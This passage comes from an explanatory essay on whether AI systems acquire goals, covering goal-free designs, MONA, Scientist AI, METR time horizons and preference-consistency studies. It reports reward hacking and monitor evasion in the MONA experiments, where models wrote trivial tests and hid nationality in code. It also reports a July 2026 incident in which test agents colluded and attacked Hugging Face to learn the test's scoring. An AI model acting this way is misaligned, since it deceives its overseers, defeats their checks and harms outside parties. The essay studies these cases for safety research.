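The AI that Shah's shopkeeper instructs each morning does the whole job itself but plans only until closing time. It therefore scores low on scale and cannot make long plans, although within the day it could be as consequentialist and flexible as any other agent.

Steven Byrnes, another researcher, commented on Shah's post and proposed an oracle, or question-answering system, that never predicts the effects of its answers. It would search its model of the world for a fixed number of computing steps and then give its best guess. Byrnes argued that it could never deceive or manipulate anyone, because both require predicting an answer's effects. In Ngo's terms, it would have little self-awareness or consequentialism. Byrnes said that how to build it was an open question. He also imagined letting people browse the model directly, like an encyclopedia. They could look up the causes of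 Alzheimer's disease, or introduce a political movement against squirrels and see how the journalists and politicians in the model react.

| Design | What it does at the factory | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | Acts as an experienced manager would | Whatever that manager would take to the owner, such as a merger |
| Approval-directed agent | Takes the actions it expects the owner to rate highest | Ratings, especially for new kinds of decision |
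| Bounded services | Forecast demand, set prices and order parts separately | What each service is for, and conflicts between them |
| Day planner | Carries out one day's instructions | About 250 sets of instructions, and all longer plans |
| Byrnes's oracle | Answers questions, for example about a price rise | Every decision |

The imitator might work for weeks without help, while the oracle needs an owner who knows what to ask. The oracle's answers can also be wrong because it ignores their effects. For example, it might say that the factory will probably survive the year but run short of cash in June. If suppliers hear this, they may stop giving credit and cause a bankruptcy that the oracle didn't predict.

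### Copying someone who has goals

Dai doubted that imitation avoids goals. Suppose a flood closes the port through which the factory gets its frames, and no manager in the records faced anything similar. To predict what a determined manager would do, the imitator has to work out what would keep the factory open, which is the same sort of calculation a goal-directed agent does. If it can't do this, Dai thought, it is more like a tool than an agent.

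Shah replied that people aren't entirely goal-directed, so a copy of a person wouldn't be either. He also thought that an assistant is less goal-directed if it changes its goals whenever its owner does. A commenter pointed out that this depends on continued training. A network trained once, on the records of an ambitious owner, would probably stay ambitious after she changed her mind. Shah agreed, and said he had been imagining a system that keeps learning and can watch the owner or ask her when it is unsure. He admitted that the imitation methods of the time didn't guarantee this. Faced with a resource it had never seen, an imitator might acquire it, leave it alone or burn it so nobody could have it.

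Dai seems to be right about the calculation, but an imitator would still differ from the person it copies as it improved. A person who becomes more capable gets better at achieving her own aims, whereas a more capable imitator, as another commenter noted, should only get better at copying the same person. This makes the imitator safer but also limits it, since a perfect copy of the manager makes no better decisions than the manager does. Shah suggested getting around this limit by running human reasoning for much longer than a person could.

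Approval-directed agents don't have this limit, but Dai thought they were much riskier because they search for whatever gets the highest estimated rating. If an agent considers 10,000 actions and its estimate is far too high for one in every thousand, about ten bad actions will look excellent, and the agent is likely to choose one of them. A manager who thinks of five options has only about a 0.5% chance of including any such action. Shah replied that people behave badly too, and that an imitator would copy this behaviour. Dai answered that people's own ideas tend to stay within the range where their judgement is reliable.

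### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a training method that resembles Christiano's design. Shah was the senior author. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach a system to do something now because it will pay off several steps later. MONA scores each step separately:

score for a step = immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later

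The overseer may consider an action's long-term effects, but must judge the action before seeing how it turns out. A system trained this way has no incentive to prepare a trick that would only work later, unless the overseer already thinks the preparation is a good idea.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. Its recorded score was high, but its programs did badly on tests the researchers had kept back. The model trained with MONA had a lower recorded score but did much better on those tests. In another experiment, a model decided on loan applications while a monitor checked its notes for any mention of nationality. The model learned to record nationality in a hidden code under ordinary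 training but not under MONA. In a simple grid world, MONA also prevented an agent from blocking a camera to score twice.

The cheating could return when approval depended on actual results, which supports Farquhar and colleagues' explanation for their success. But the language-model tasks had only two steps, while running a factory for a year takes thousands. The method also can't prevent a single bad action that the overseer likes, or remove a goal the model acquired elsewhere in training.

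It may also rule out good strategies. Top players at first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a blunder, so an overseer who had to approve each move would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their agents won't learn excellent but incomprehensible strategies. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited, but presented it as something to understand before anyone trains strongly superhuman AI.

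### What goal-directed designs have in their favour

In comments on Shah's post, Dai was about equally pessimistic about designs with and without goals, but thought those with goals had some advantages. One was that researchers already had theory about goal-directed agents, which might eventually let them reason rigorously about whether a particular agent was safe. They had no comparable theory of corrigibility, meaning a system's willingness to let people correct it, and Dai wasn't sure one was possible.

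Shah also preferred formal solutions but didn't think there was time for one, and he thought an adequate informal solution would very likely be good enough. Dai answered that theory helps people think clearly even when they aren't proving anything, and found corrigible agents really confusing to think about. Shah strongly agreed and called this the biggest drawback of trying to build systems without goals.

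The next advantage Dai listed for goal-directed agents was that they look for efficient methods without being separately designed to, whereas designers of the alternatives have to achieve efficiency and safety together. Under competitive pressure, those designers might end up with something close to a goal-directed agent anyway. Shah replied that the risk of catastrophe lowers the standard that the alternatives have to meet, but this argument applies only to builders who expect to bear enough of the harm.

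Dai also thought that goal-directed agents could depend less on fallible people. An owner who keeps making the decisions can be manipulated, and her values may change for the worse. Shah pointed out that a goal has to come from people too. Dai suggested giving the AI the goal of deferring to idealised people, roughly people as they would be if they were wiser and better informed. Shah said that real people could choose to defer in the same way, but Dai feared that something might corrupt them before they could. Shah accepted that a goal-directed AI could solve this problem and that it wasn't clear an AI without goals could. But this advantage depends on somebody managing to give an AI that goal, and Shah was looking for alternatives because that is difficult.

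### A planner that seeks nothing

Kosoy, who had also disputed Shah's account of the coherence argument, doubted that people could do much of the planning and leave the rest to a machine. In Kosoy's view, planning can't be split so that people do an easy part and the machine does a hard part that involves no planning. The factory's owner might ask an oracle for excellent forecasts of steel prices and never think to ask about a new import tax on bicycles. Knowing what to ask is already much of the planning, and a system that answers only when it is confident makes planning harder still. Kosoy therefore expected such systems to lose to ones that could plan by themselves.

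Shah agreed that people shouldn't have to do much of the planning, but denied that a machine able to plan must seek anything. He gave the example of Google Maps, which finds a good route without trying to acquire resources or protect itself. A much more capable system might likewise find plans that people could carry out to get what they want.

Kosoy answered that Google Maps isn't general. It searches within a model that people gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system has to build its own model of the world from very little. Any model that is good enough will show that resources and survival are useful for almost everything. This is a stronger reply to the example than to the idea behind it, because a system can know that something is useful without wanting it. A historian can know that armies help people stay in power without wanting an army, and a planning system might have the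 same knowledge and use it only to answer questions.

Having a person carry out the plan didn't reassure Kosoy either. If the owner can't understand the plan, she is only an extension of the machine, and if she can, she might as well approve it and let the machine do the work. This argument seems right for a plan that never needs to change. But a factory's plan for the year will need many changes, and an owner carrying it out has a chance to notice in June that she no longer wants what she approved in January.

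### Scientist AI

The most developed recent proposal is Scientist AI, which 2018 Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Bengio then launched LawZero, a research organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). The central part of Scientist AI, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* (2026), a user enters "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and gets 0.05.

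The Predictor would learn from much the same text as a language model, but in a different form. A language model learns to continue what people write, including text in which they lie or try to save themselves. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model can pick up human drives this way. This is a version of Dai's worry about imitation. They propose labeling most of the text as claims that somebody made, and using a separate form for measurements, proofs and the results of running programs.

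The Predictor is trained to explain why someone wrote a given statement, such as that the Earth is flat. One possible part of the explanation is that the Earth really is flat, so the Predictor assigns a probability to that hypothesis. Because hypotheses have the same form as established facts, people can later ask the Predictor what is true instead of what somebody would say.

The other main requirement is consequence-invariance, meaning that training never rewards the Predictor for what its answers lead to. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, then plays badly for Brazil to make sure it does. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its future forecasts might likewise act to make the world easier to forecast. The Predictor's score depends only on how well it explains a fixed set of past data, so interfering with the world can't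 improve that score.

Byrnes proposed a different protection, an oracle that would never model the effects of its answers. The Predictor can forecast those effects when asked, so it has some of what Ngo calls self-awareness. It can therefore handle the nervous suppliers by estimating the chance of bankruptcy *if* its answer becomes public. It also allows a safety check in which a separate program, before releasing an answer, queries the Predictor about how much the release would raise the risk of some specified harm. If someone asks whether a recipe for a deadly toxin would work, and the Predictor estimates a 30% chance of resulting harm, the program withholds the answer. But Byrnes's argument that an oracle can't manipulate anyone doesn't apply to the Predictor, so its safety depends much more on its training.

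Bengio and colleagues offer a proof about that training. They call a Predictor dangerous if, even with the safety check, using it would raise the risk of a specified harm too far. Under their assumptions,

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

A random network is usually harmless only because it can't do much, so they group possible Predictors by how well they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100 (both invented numbers), the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

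The inequality is reassuring only if R and C are both small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many false answers that fit together, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such a pattern. Both reasons are plausible, but nobody has measured R or C for a large trained network. A learned optimiser hidden in the network might answer honestly except when safety was at stake. The researchers reply that it would have to give so many coordinated wrong answers that its training score would suffer. They acknowledge that the Predictor might have beliefs it can't put into words, which their method would not reveal. The result also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the Predictor.

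### Whether any of these designs can compete

Nobody has yet shown that a general system without goals of its own can match one that has them. There are examples in narrow fields, such as AlphaGo's network, which Shah didn't consider goal-directed when it plays without searching ahead. But Go is a game in which the board position contains everything that matters to the next move, while a system managing a factory couldn't get everything it needs from the accounts.

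In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said he expected Scientist AI to be more capable than a standard model of the same size. It would have to reason in explicit steps, and a model that learns why things happen should cope better when circumstances change. The interviewer was sceptical because, if that were true, AI companies would have a commercial reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept the companies focused on small improvements to what they already had.

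To settle the question, he planned to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size and training data. He also planned to retrain larger existing models, which takes less computation but loses the mathematical guarantee. His team had already run into a problem with the comparison. Most of the openly available models they tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training on anything, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. In November 2026 LawZero still described Scientist AI as something it was building, and its list of research included theory and experiments on other organisations' models, but no trained Predictor.

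Scientist AI could be useful before it can compete as a general system. Its first job would be to check the actions that ordinary AI agents propose and block those likely to cause harm. This requires forecasting harm well but not being able to run a company. The checker would still need to be fairly capable, because a much more intelligent agent would, Bengio expects, find cases that the checker gets wrong.

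Bengio now also intends to build an agent for work that customers want an AI to do by itself. It would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm, then choose what to do based on those estimates. He told 80,000 Hours that he could have explained this part of the plan better, because he had talked mostly about systems that don't act, while "what the world is demanding and building are these agents that have goals".

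## What happened when language models were made into agents

When Ngo published his six criteria in September 2020, the most capable general systems were language models that only predicted text. Developers have since made these models far better at prediction and trained many of them to act as agents. Their history is therefore a test of whether goals come from intelligence itself, as the older arguments suggested, or from demand and training, as Shah and Ngo thought.

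| What to check | If intelligence brings goals | If demand and training bring them |
|---|---|---|
| Text predictors as they improve | They begin to act like agents | They predict better but stay passive |
| One model before and after training on tasks | Little difference | A large difference |
| Work that a program can mark, and work it can't | Agency grows in both | Agency grows mostly where a program can mark the work |
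| Which systems become agents | All sufficiently capable ones | The ones customers will pay for |

Ngo's position was milder than the one in the right-hand column. He expected very intelligent systems to acquire the six traits of agency more easily. He said he could imagine very capable language models without those traits, but he did not predict them. The arrival of commercial agents therefore doesn't refute him. A text predictor that began pursuing goals when nobody had trained it or set it up to do so would count heavily against him.

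### From predicting text to following instructions

OpenAI presented GPT-3 in May 2020. The model learned from existing text by guessing what came next, and the training code scored each guess:

error = −ln(probability the model gave to what actually came next)

A model that gives the right word a probability of 0.5 has an error of 0.69, and one that gives it 0.9 has an error of 0.11. The training text already exists, so the model can't lower its error by changing anything in the world. This training doesn't reward a system for considering the effects of its words, which a system with self-awareness and consequentialism in Ngo's sense would do.

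GPT-3 was passive in this way. When OpenAI asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced similar requests, such as one to explain gravity to a six-year-old. This was a reasonable guess about how such a document continues, but it didn't help the person asking.

GPT-3 could still write like someone with a goal. To continue a story about a general besieging a city, a model has to predict what the general would try next, and doing that well requires some grasp of planning. But the goal changes with the document. If the next story is about a baker who wants to retire, the model will predict what the baker would do.

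InstructGPT followed in early 2022. People wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's attempts, another network learned to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning then pushed the model towards answers with high predicted rankings. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This suggests that a readiness to do what people ask doesn't simply come with capability, since the larger model should then have had more of it.

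Following an instruction requires only a little agency. The answer ends after a few hundred words, and training doesn't score anything that happens afterwards, so it creates no pressure towards large-scale goals. This comparison separates the effects of size from those of training, which few later comparisons do. In the same year, Ngo and colleagues argued that AGIs trained like the most capable models then available could learn to act deceptively to get higher reward. Ngo's concern had shifted from what prediction might produce to what developers were adding to it.

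### A loop around the model

Developers can also make an agent without changing the model. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* describes programs that call a language model repeatedly, store a goal in plain language, and revise their plans as results come in. If a user entered "find a cheap flight to Lisbon" as the goal, the program would prompt the model for a search query, run the search, give the model the results, and prompt it for the next step.

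The resulting agent is the program and the model together, which fits Ngo's remark that the six traits need not all belong to a single network. The loop achieves little unless the model is good enough at planning. But somebody has to write the loop, and the model does nothing between calls.

The essay argues that such agents make catastrophe less likely because people can read their goals and predict their behaviour much as they predict each other's. This is reassuring as long as the written goal determines the agent's behaviour. It is less reassuring once developers train the model itself on long tasks, because training can give the model habits that nobody wrote down.

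### One model before and after training

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a cleaner test of what such training does. It applied reinforcement learning to a base model, one trained only to predict text, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The reward was based on whether the final answer was right and whether the model had laid out its work in the required format.

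On a mathematics competition for American school students, the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers also became much longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches. In Ngo's terms, the change was in planning and flexibility. The result provides little evidence about consequentialism or scale, since the task ends once the model answers.

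A team at Tsinghua University complicated this result later that year. They found that base models given many attempts at each problem could match or overtake versions of themselves that had gone through this kind of training. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

probability of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem in only 2% of attempts has a better than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly made the models reliable at tasks they could already do occasionally. This somewhat supports the idea that intelligence supplies the parts of agency, since the models had already learned the necessary steps through prediction.

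For an agent, though, reliability matters a lot. If a job takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the job 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish it 82% of the time. A base model that occasionally writes a good plan is far from a system that carries one out.

Outsiders can't easily repeat DeepSeek's comparison on the leading commercial agents, because companies seldom release the base models behind them. Base models are also becoming less pure examples of prediction, because the web now contains a lot of text by chatbots and agents, and a model trained to predict that text learns to imitate them.

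### What developers wanted

The companies that built agents had expected to do so. OpenAI's 2018 charter, written two years before GPT-3, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it said it had optimised the model somewhat less for mathematics and programming competitions and more for the tasks businesses use language models for.

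Companies have an interest in saying that customers want what they sell. Anthropic's explanation is better evidence than most such claims because it says the company gave up some performance on prestigious tests in favor of work that customers pay for. Ngo had predicted that demand would shape training in this way.

By early 2026 the market for agents was varied. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used products in three groups: chat assistants with tools for taking actions, agents that operate a web browser, and agents for companies. It includes only highly agentic products, so it can't show what share of all AI use agents account for.

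Buyers' enthusiasm for agents also has limits. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites forecasts by the research firm Gartner that up to 40% of companies' applications will include specialised agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025, but that companies will cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of costs, doubtful value or poor risk control. Although these are analysts' projections, they fit Ngo's qualified argument that economic pressure would favour agents as long as alignment problems did not become serious early.

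### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI agents. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

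probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1 (an invented value), the model succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks but 80% of the time only on tasks of up to three hours.

METR published its newest measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The earlier figures below come from Kwa and colleagues, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

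| Model | Date of METR's figure | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. She decided within two months that this was much too conservative. The later figures are less certain than the early ones. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The November update added much longer tasks.

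The same proportional increase in task length can add very different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

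A time horizon measures difficulty, and METR stresses that it isn't how long an AI can work by itself. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like fixing a complicated program in which each fix exposes another fault.

That makes the measure indirect evidence about several of Ngo's criteria. To finish such a repair, an agent must plan, adapt to what it finds and persist. But it can do so without caring about anything beyond the program, so a long time horizon doesn't imply a large-scale goal. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes an agent's capability (how well it does on tests) from its autonomy (how far it acts without a user's involvement). It notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability.

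### Where answers are hard to check

If agents come from training, they should improve fastest at tasks that a program can grade automatically, because developers can reward success on those tasks millions of times. The November results broadly fit this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has driven gains in programming and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

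Other evidence supports this conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

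The gap may also exist because real work is messier. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee could do in two hours, rather than someone who knows the project well. It also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic checks score it. Agents may therefore look strong on checkable tasks partly because the checks miss faults that a colleague would notice.

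### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate while OpenAI was testing them on cybersecurity tasks, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring worked, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

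Behaviour like this meets most of Ngo's criteria to a considerable degree. The agents understood that they were taking a test and worried about how a grader would view what they had already done, which is self-awareness in his sense. They planned projects lasting days and judged options by whether they would lead to a passing score. Because of an oversight in the test, many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they looked for another way instead of repeating the same attempts.

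Scale is the interesting criterion here, because the agents used ambitious means for a small end. Ngo would have given up on his cup at that point, but these agents knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks and went ahead to pass a test. They seem to have lacked the ordinary sense of context that Ngo thought might keep an AI's goals modest. At least one agent did have it, and a comment on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* points out that this agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part.

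The agents were also coherent as a group. One assigned hundreds of jobs to others, and some risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the rest. Ngo had found it hard to imagine how AIs with no experience of each other would cooperate, though he expected copies of a single AI to understand each other well. The agents in the attack came from only a few models, so the incident fits that expectation but doesn't show how agents from unrelated developers would behave.

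The cause of the agents' behavior is much less clear. OpenAI described the main model as highly persistent, which suggests that training contributed, and commenters pointed out that the test told agents to hack and gave many of them tasks with no legitimate solution. But the investigators could not question that model, and earlier incidents during training were outside their remit. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to examine the motives behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them. Until someone does this, the behavior can be attributed either to intelligence, with capable systems finding a goal-directed strategy nobody had asked for, or to training in which developers rewarded these systems for passing tests.

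### Most people still ask questions

Agents have not replaced the question-answering systems that Ngo had in mind. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT conversations up to mid-2025 found that users asked for information or advice in about half of messages, and that these messages were growing faster than requests to produce something. In most of the rest, users asked for writing or some other output, which one reply can usually supply.

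Large companies supervise their agents closely. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* cites a 2026 survey by Dynatrace, a firm that sells monitoring software, in which about half of these companies' agent projects were still trials and people checked 69% of agents' decisions. This arrangement is closer to Shah's shopkeeper using his day planner than to a machine running the shop.

This shows that people don't have to use capable models as agents, and that demand for plain answers is large, but it doesn't show that the models people talk to have stayed passive. A developer can sell one model as both a chatbot and an agent, which costs less than training two. Customers who want agents may therefore determine how everyone else's model is trained, and someone who asks for a soup recipe may get it from a network that has spent much of its training finishing long programming jobs.

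### Capability, training and demand rose together

METR's figures go back to models from 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimates that the length of tasks models can finish grew about threefold a year before 2024 and has grown about tenfold a year since. In the earlier period, developers were mostly improving prediction and teaching models to follow instructions, so models were getting better at finishing longer tasks before most training for agents began. This is evidence that capability contributes to agency. However, METR put each model in a loop with tools and a task, which supplied part of the agency from outside.

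The faster growth coincided with the spread of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The essay predicted that the pace would fall in 2026 or 2027, once such training took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. It had not fallen by November 2026, when Faisal reported a doubling every 3.6 months, still about tenfold a year. The timing suggests that reinforcement learning matters a great deal. But companies also bought more computing power and wrote better loops in those years, and time horizons alone can't show how much each contributed.

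The effect of demand is even harder to isolate, because demand depends on capability. Few businesses would have paid for an agent built on GPT-3, which could barely follow a request. Once models could do useful work, sales of agents gave developers money and a reason to train more capable models. Ngo's prediction that buyers would push researchers towards agentic systems came true, but perhaps only because models had become intelligent enough to be worth making into agents.

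InstructGPT and DeepSeek's experiment are the most informative cases, because in each the training changed while the model's size stayed the same or shrank. Both support Ngo's view over the idea that agency simply appears as intelligence grows. Neither involved a system as capable as those of late 2026, and the leading developers now routinely train their best models for agent work. A direct test would require a predictor as large as those systems, trained on text without agents' records and never rewarded for finishing a task. LawZero's planned comparison of Scientist AI with ordinary models comes closest, but its first models will be much smaller.

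## How consistent current models are when tested

An agent that can finish a week's work must keep to its task for a long time, but this doesn't show that all its behaviour serves one goal, or that more capable models are more unified than weaker ones. Grace expected systems with conflicting preferences to face pressure to resolve them. Ngo couldn't rule out an AGI whose separate modules worked against each other. Researchers have since run experiments on this, and their results seem to conflict partly because they use the word "coherence" for different things:

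- Consistent preferences: a system's choices fit together as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. It doesn't, for example, prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.
- Unity: all parts of a system work towards the one plan it judges best. This is Ngo's criterion.
- Repeatability: a system does much the same thing whenever it gets the same task.

A system can be repeatable without having preferences or a plan, as a stopped clock is. A system's actions can also serve a goal without being very repeatable. For example, a cook may make a different dinner every evening, but everything she does on a given evening may serve that evening's dinner.

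### Ranking 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models for consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Each question offered two of these and told the model to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked repeatedly and in both orders, because a model doesn't always give the same answer. They then looked for an average utility μ and a spread σ for each outcome that would best reproduce the answers:

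P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Φ converts a score into a probability, with Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) = 0.84. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and the square root is 1, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

Larger models were more consistent. In the largest, less than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the fruit trader's, and the fitted utilities predicted choices better than for small models. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the expected utility of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

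Mazeika and colleagues fixed the outcomes in advance and used some answers to predict others, so Shah's objection that any behaviour fits some utility function doesn't apply. The models could have failed this test, and the small ones did much worse on it.

It is less clear that the fitted numbers describe what a model values. They implied, for instance, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries on a five-point scale with a neutral answer, and GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally. On a four-point scale without one, a ranking of countries reappeared.

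Mazeika and colleagues had checked whether wording mattered by translating the questions into six other languages, changing the punctuation and labels, rephrasing the question and surrounding it with software logs. GPT-4o's rankings barely changed. They also argued that a forced choice can record indifference, because an indifferent model tends to give the same letter whichever outcome that letter stands for. But GPT-4o evidently treated lives as equal only when it had an explicit way to do so.

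Larger changes to the question had larger effects. A reader who reran the experiment with the choice described differently found much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions. One of the researchers replied that the new wording described different states of the world, but agreed that the models have no single utility function. Letting a model reason before answering also brought the exchange rates much closer to one life for one life. The models' answers are stable under superficial changes, but depend on which answers they can give and how much they can reason before answering.

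### One ranking or several

Later studies have also found consistent preferences, with exceptions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) scored models on transitivity, with 1 meaning no cycles. Scores ranged from 0.957 for a small Qwen model to 1.000 for the most advanced OpenAI models in the study. But the models violated another common condition, that adding a third option shouldn't change the choice between the original two. For example, someone would violate it by picking tea over coffee, then switching to coffee after learning that there is also juice.

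Models' choices were less consistent on moral questions. *Do large language models rank moral values* (2026) gave five models 12 sets of choices each, varying the seriousness of the situation and the order of presentation. A single ranking of moral principles fitted 36 of the 60 sets. GPT-5.2 had the highest score, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a single ranking.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that inconsistent choices often come from several consistent rankings. Suppose a model follows each of these rankings a third of the time:

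A, B, C &nbsp;&nbsp;|&nbsp;&nbsp; B, C, A &nbsp;&nbsp;|&nbsp;&nbsp; C, A, B

The model will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times out of three. Each ranking is consistent, but the combined choices form a cycle. Voters with consistent rankings can produce the same cycle in an election.

Researchers asked seven models to compare jokes, people in the path of a runaway car, the populations of American cities, and the half-lives of atoms. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly every case, the irregularities were too large to be explained by a single ranking with random noise, and a mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better.

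This refutes Mazeika and colleagues less directly than it seems to. The test assumes the same amount of noise for every option, whereas *Utility Engineering* lets the noise differ between outcomes. A single ranking with varying noise can produce some of the same irregularities, but not a true cycle, so the choice about the athlete remains a problem.

Some of the extra moral rankings may reflect different mistakes or rules of thumb rather than rival sets of values. Such differences presumably explain why the best mixture for OLMo 3 7B, a small model, contained nearly five rankings of cities by population, a question with a factual answer. One ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas, but the jokes required about three, so a model can be consistent on one subject and not on another.

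An assistant that works for someone else also needs a consistent idea of what that person wants. If someone would pay $30 for one lamp and $20 for another, they should be willing to pay $10 to swap the cheaper lamp for the more expensive one. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found that no single utility function could reproduce models' estimates of such amounts. A model could therefore have stable preferences of its own and still give inconsistent help to the person it works for.

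### Whether a preferred outcome improves the work

A model's ranking of outcomes would matter more for safety if it affected what the model does when nobody asks it to choose. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, which supports the earlier finding of consistent preferences.

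They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome was either one the model had ranked highly, such as saving the lives of people of a favoured nationality, or one it had ranked low. A panel of other models compared the entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

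| Comparison | How often judges preferred the work under the first condition |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong request for effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

A preferred outcome made no reliable difference for any model on any task. The other comparisons show that this wasn't because the models had no room for improvement or because the judges couldn't recognise better work.

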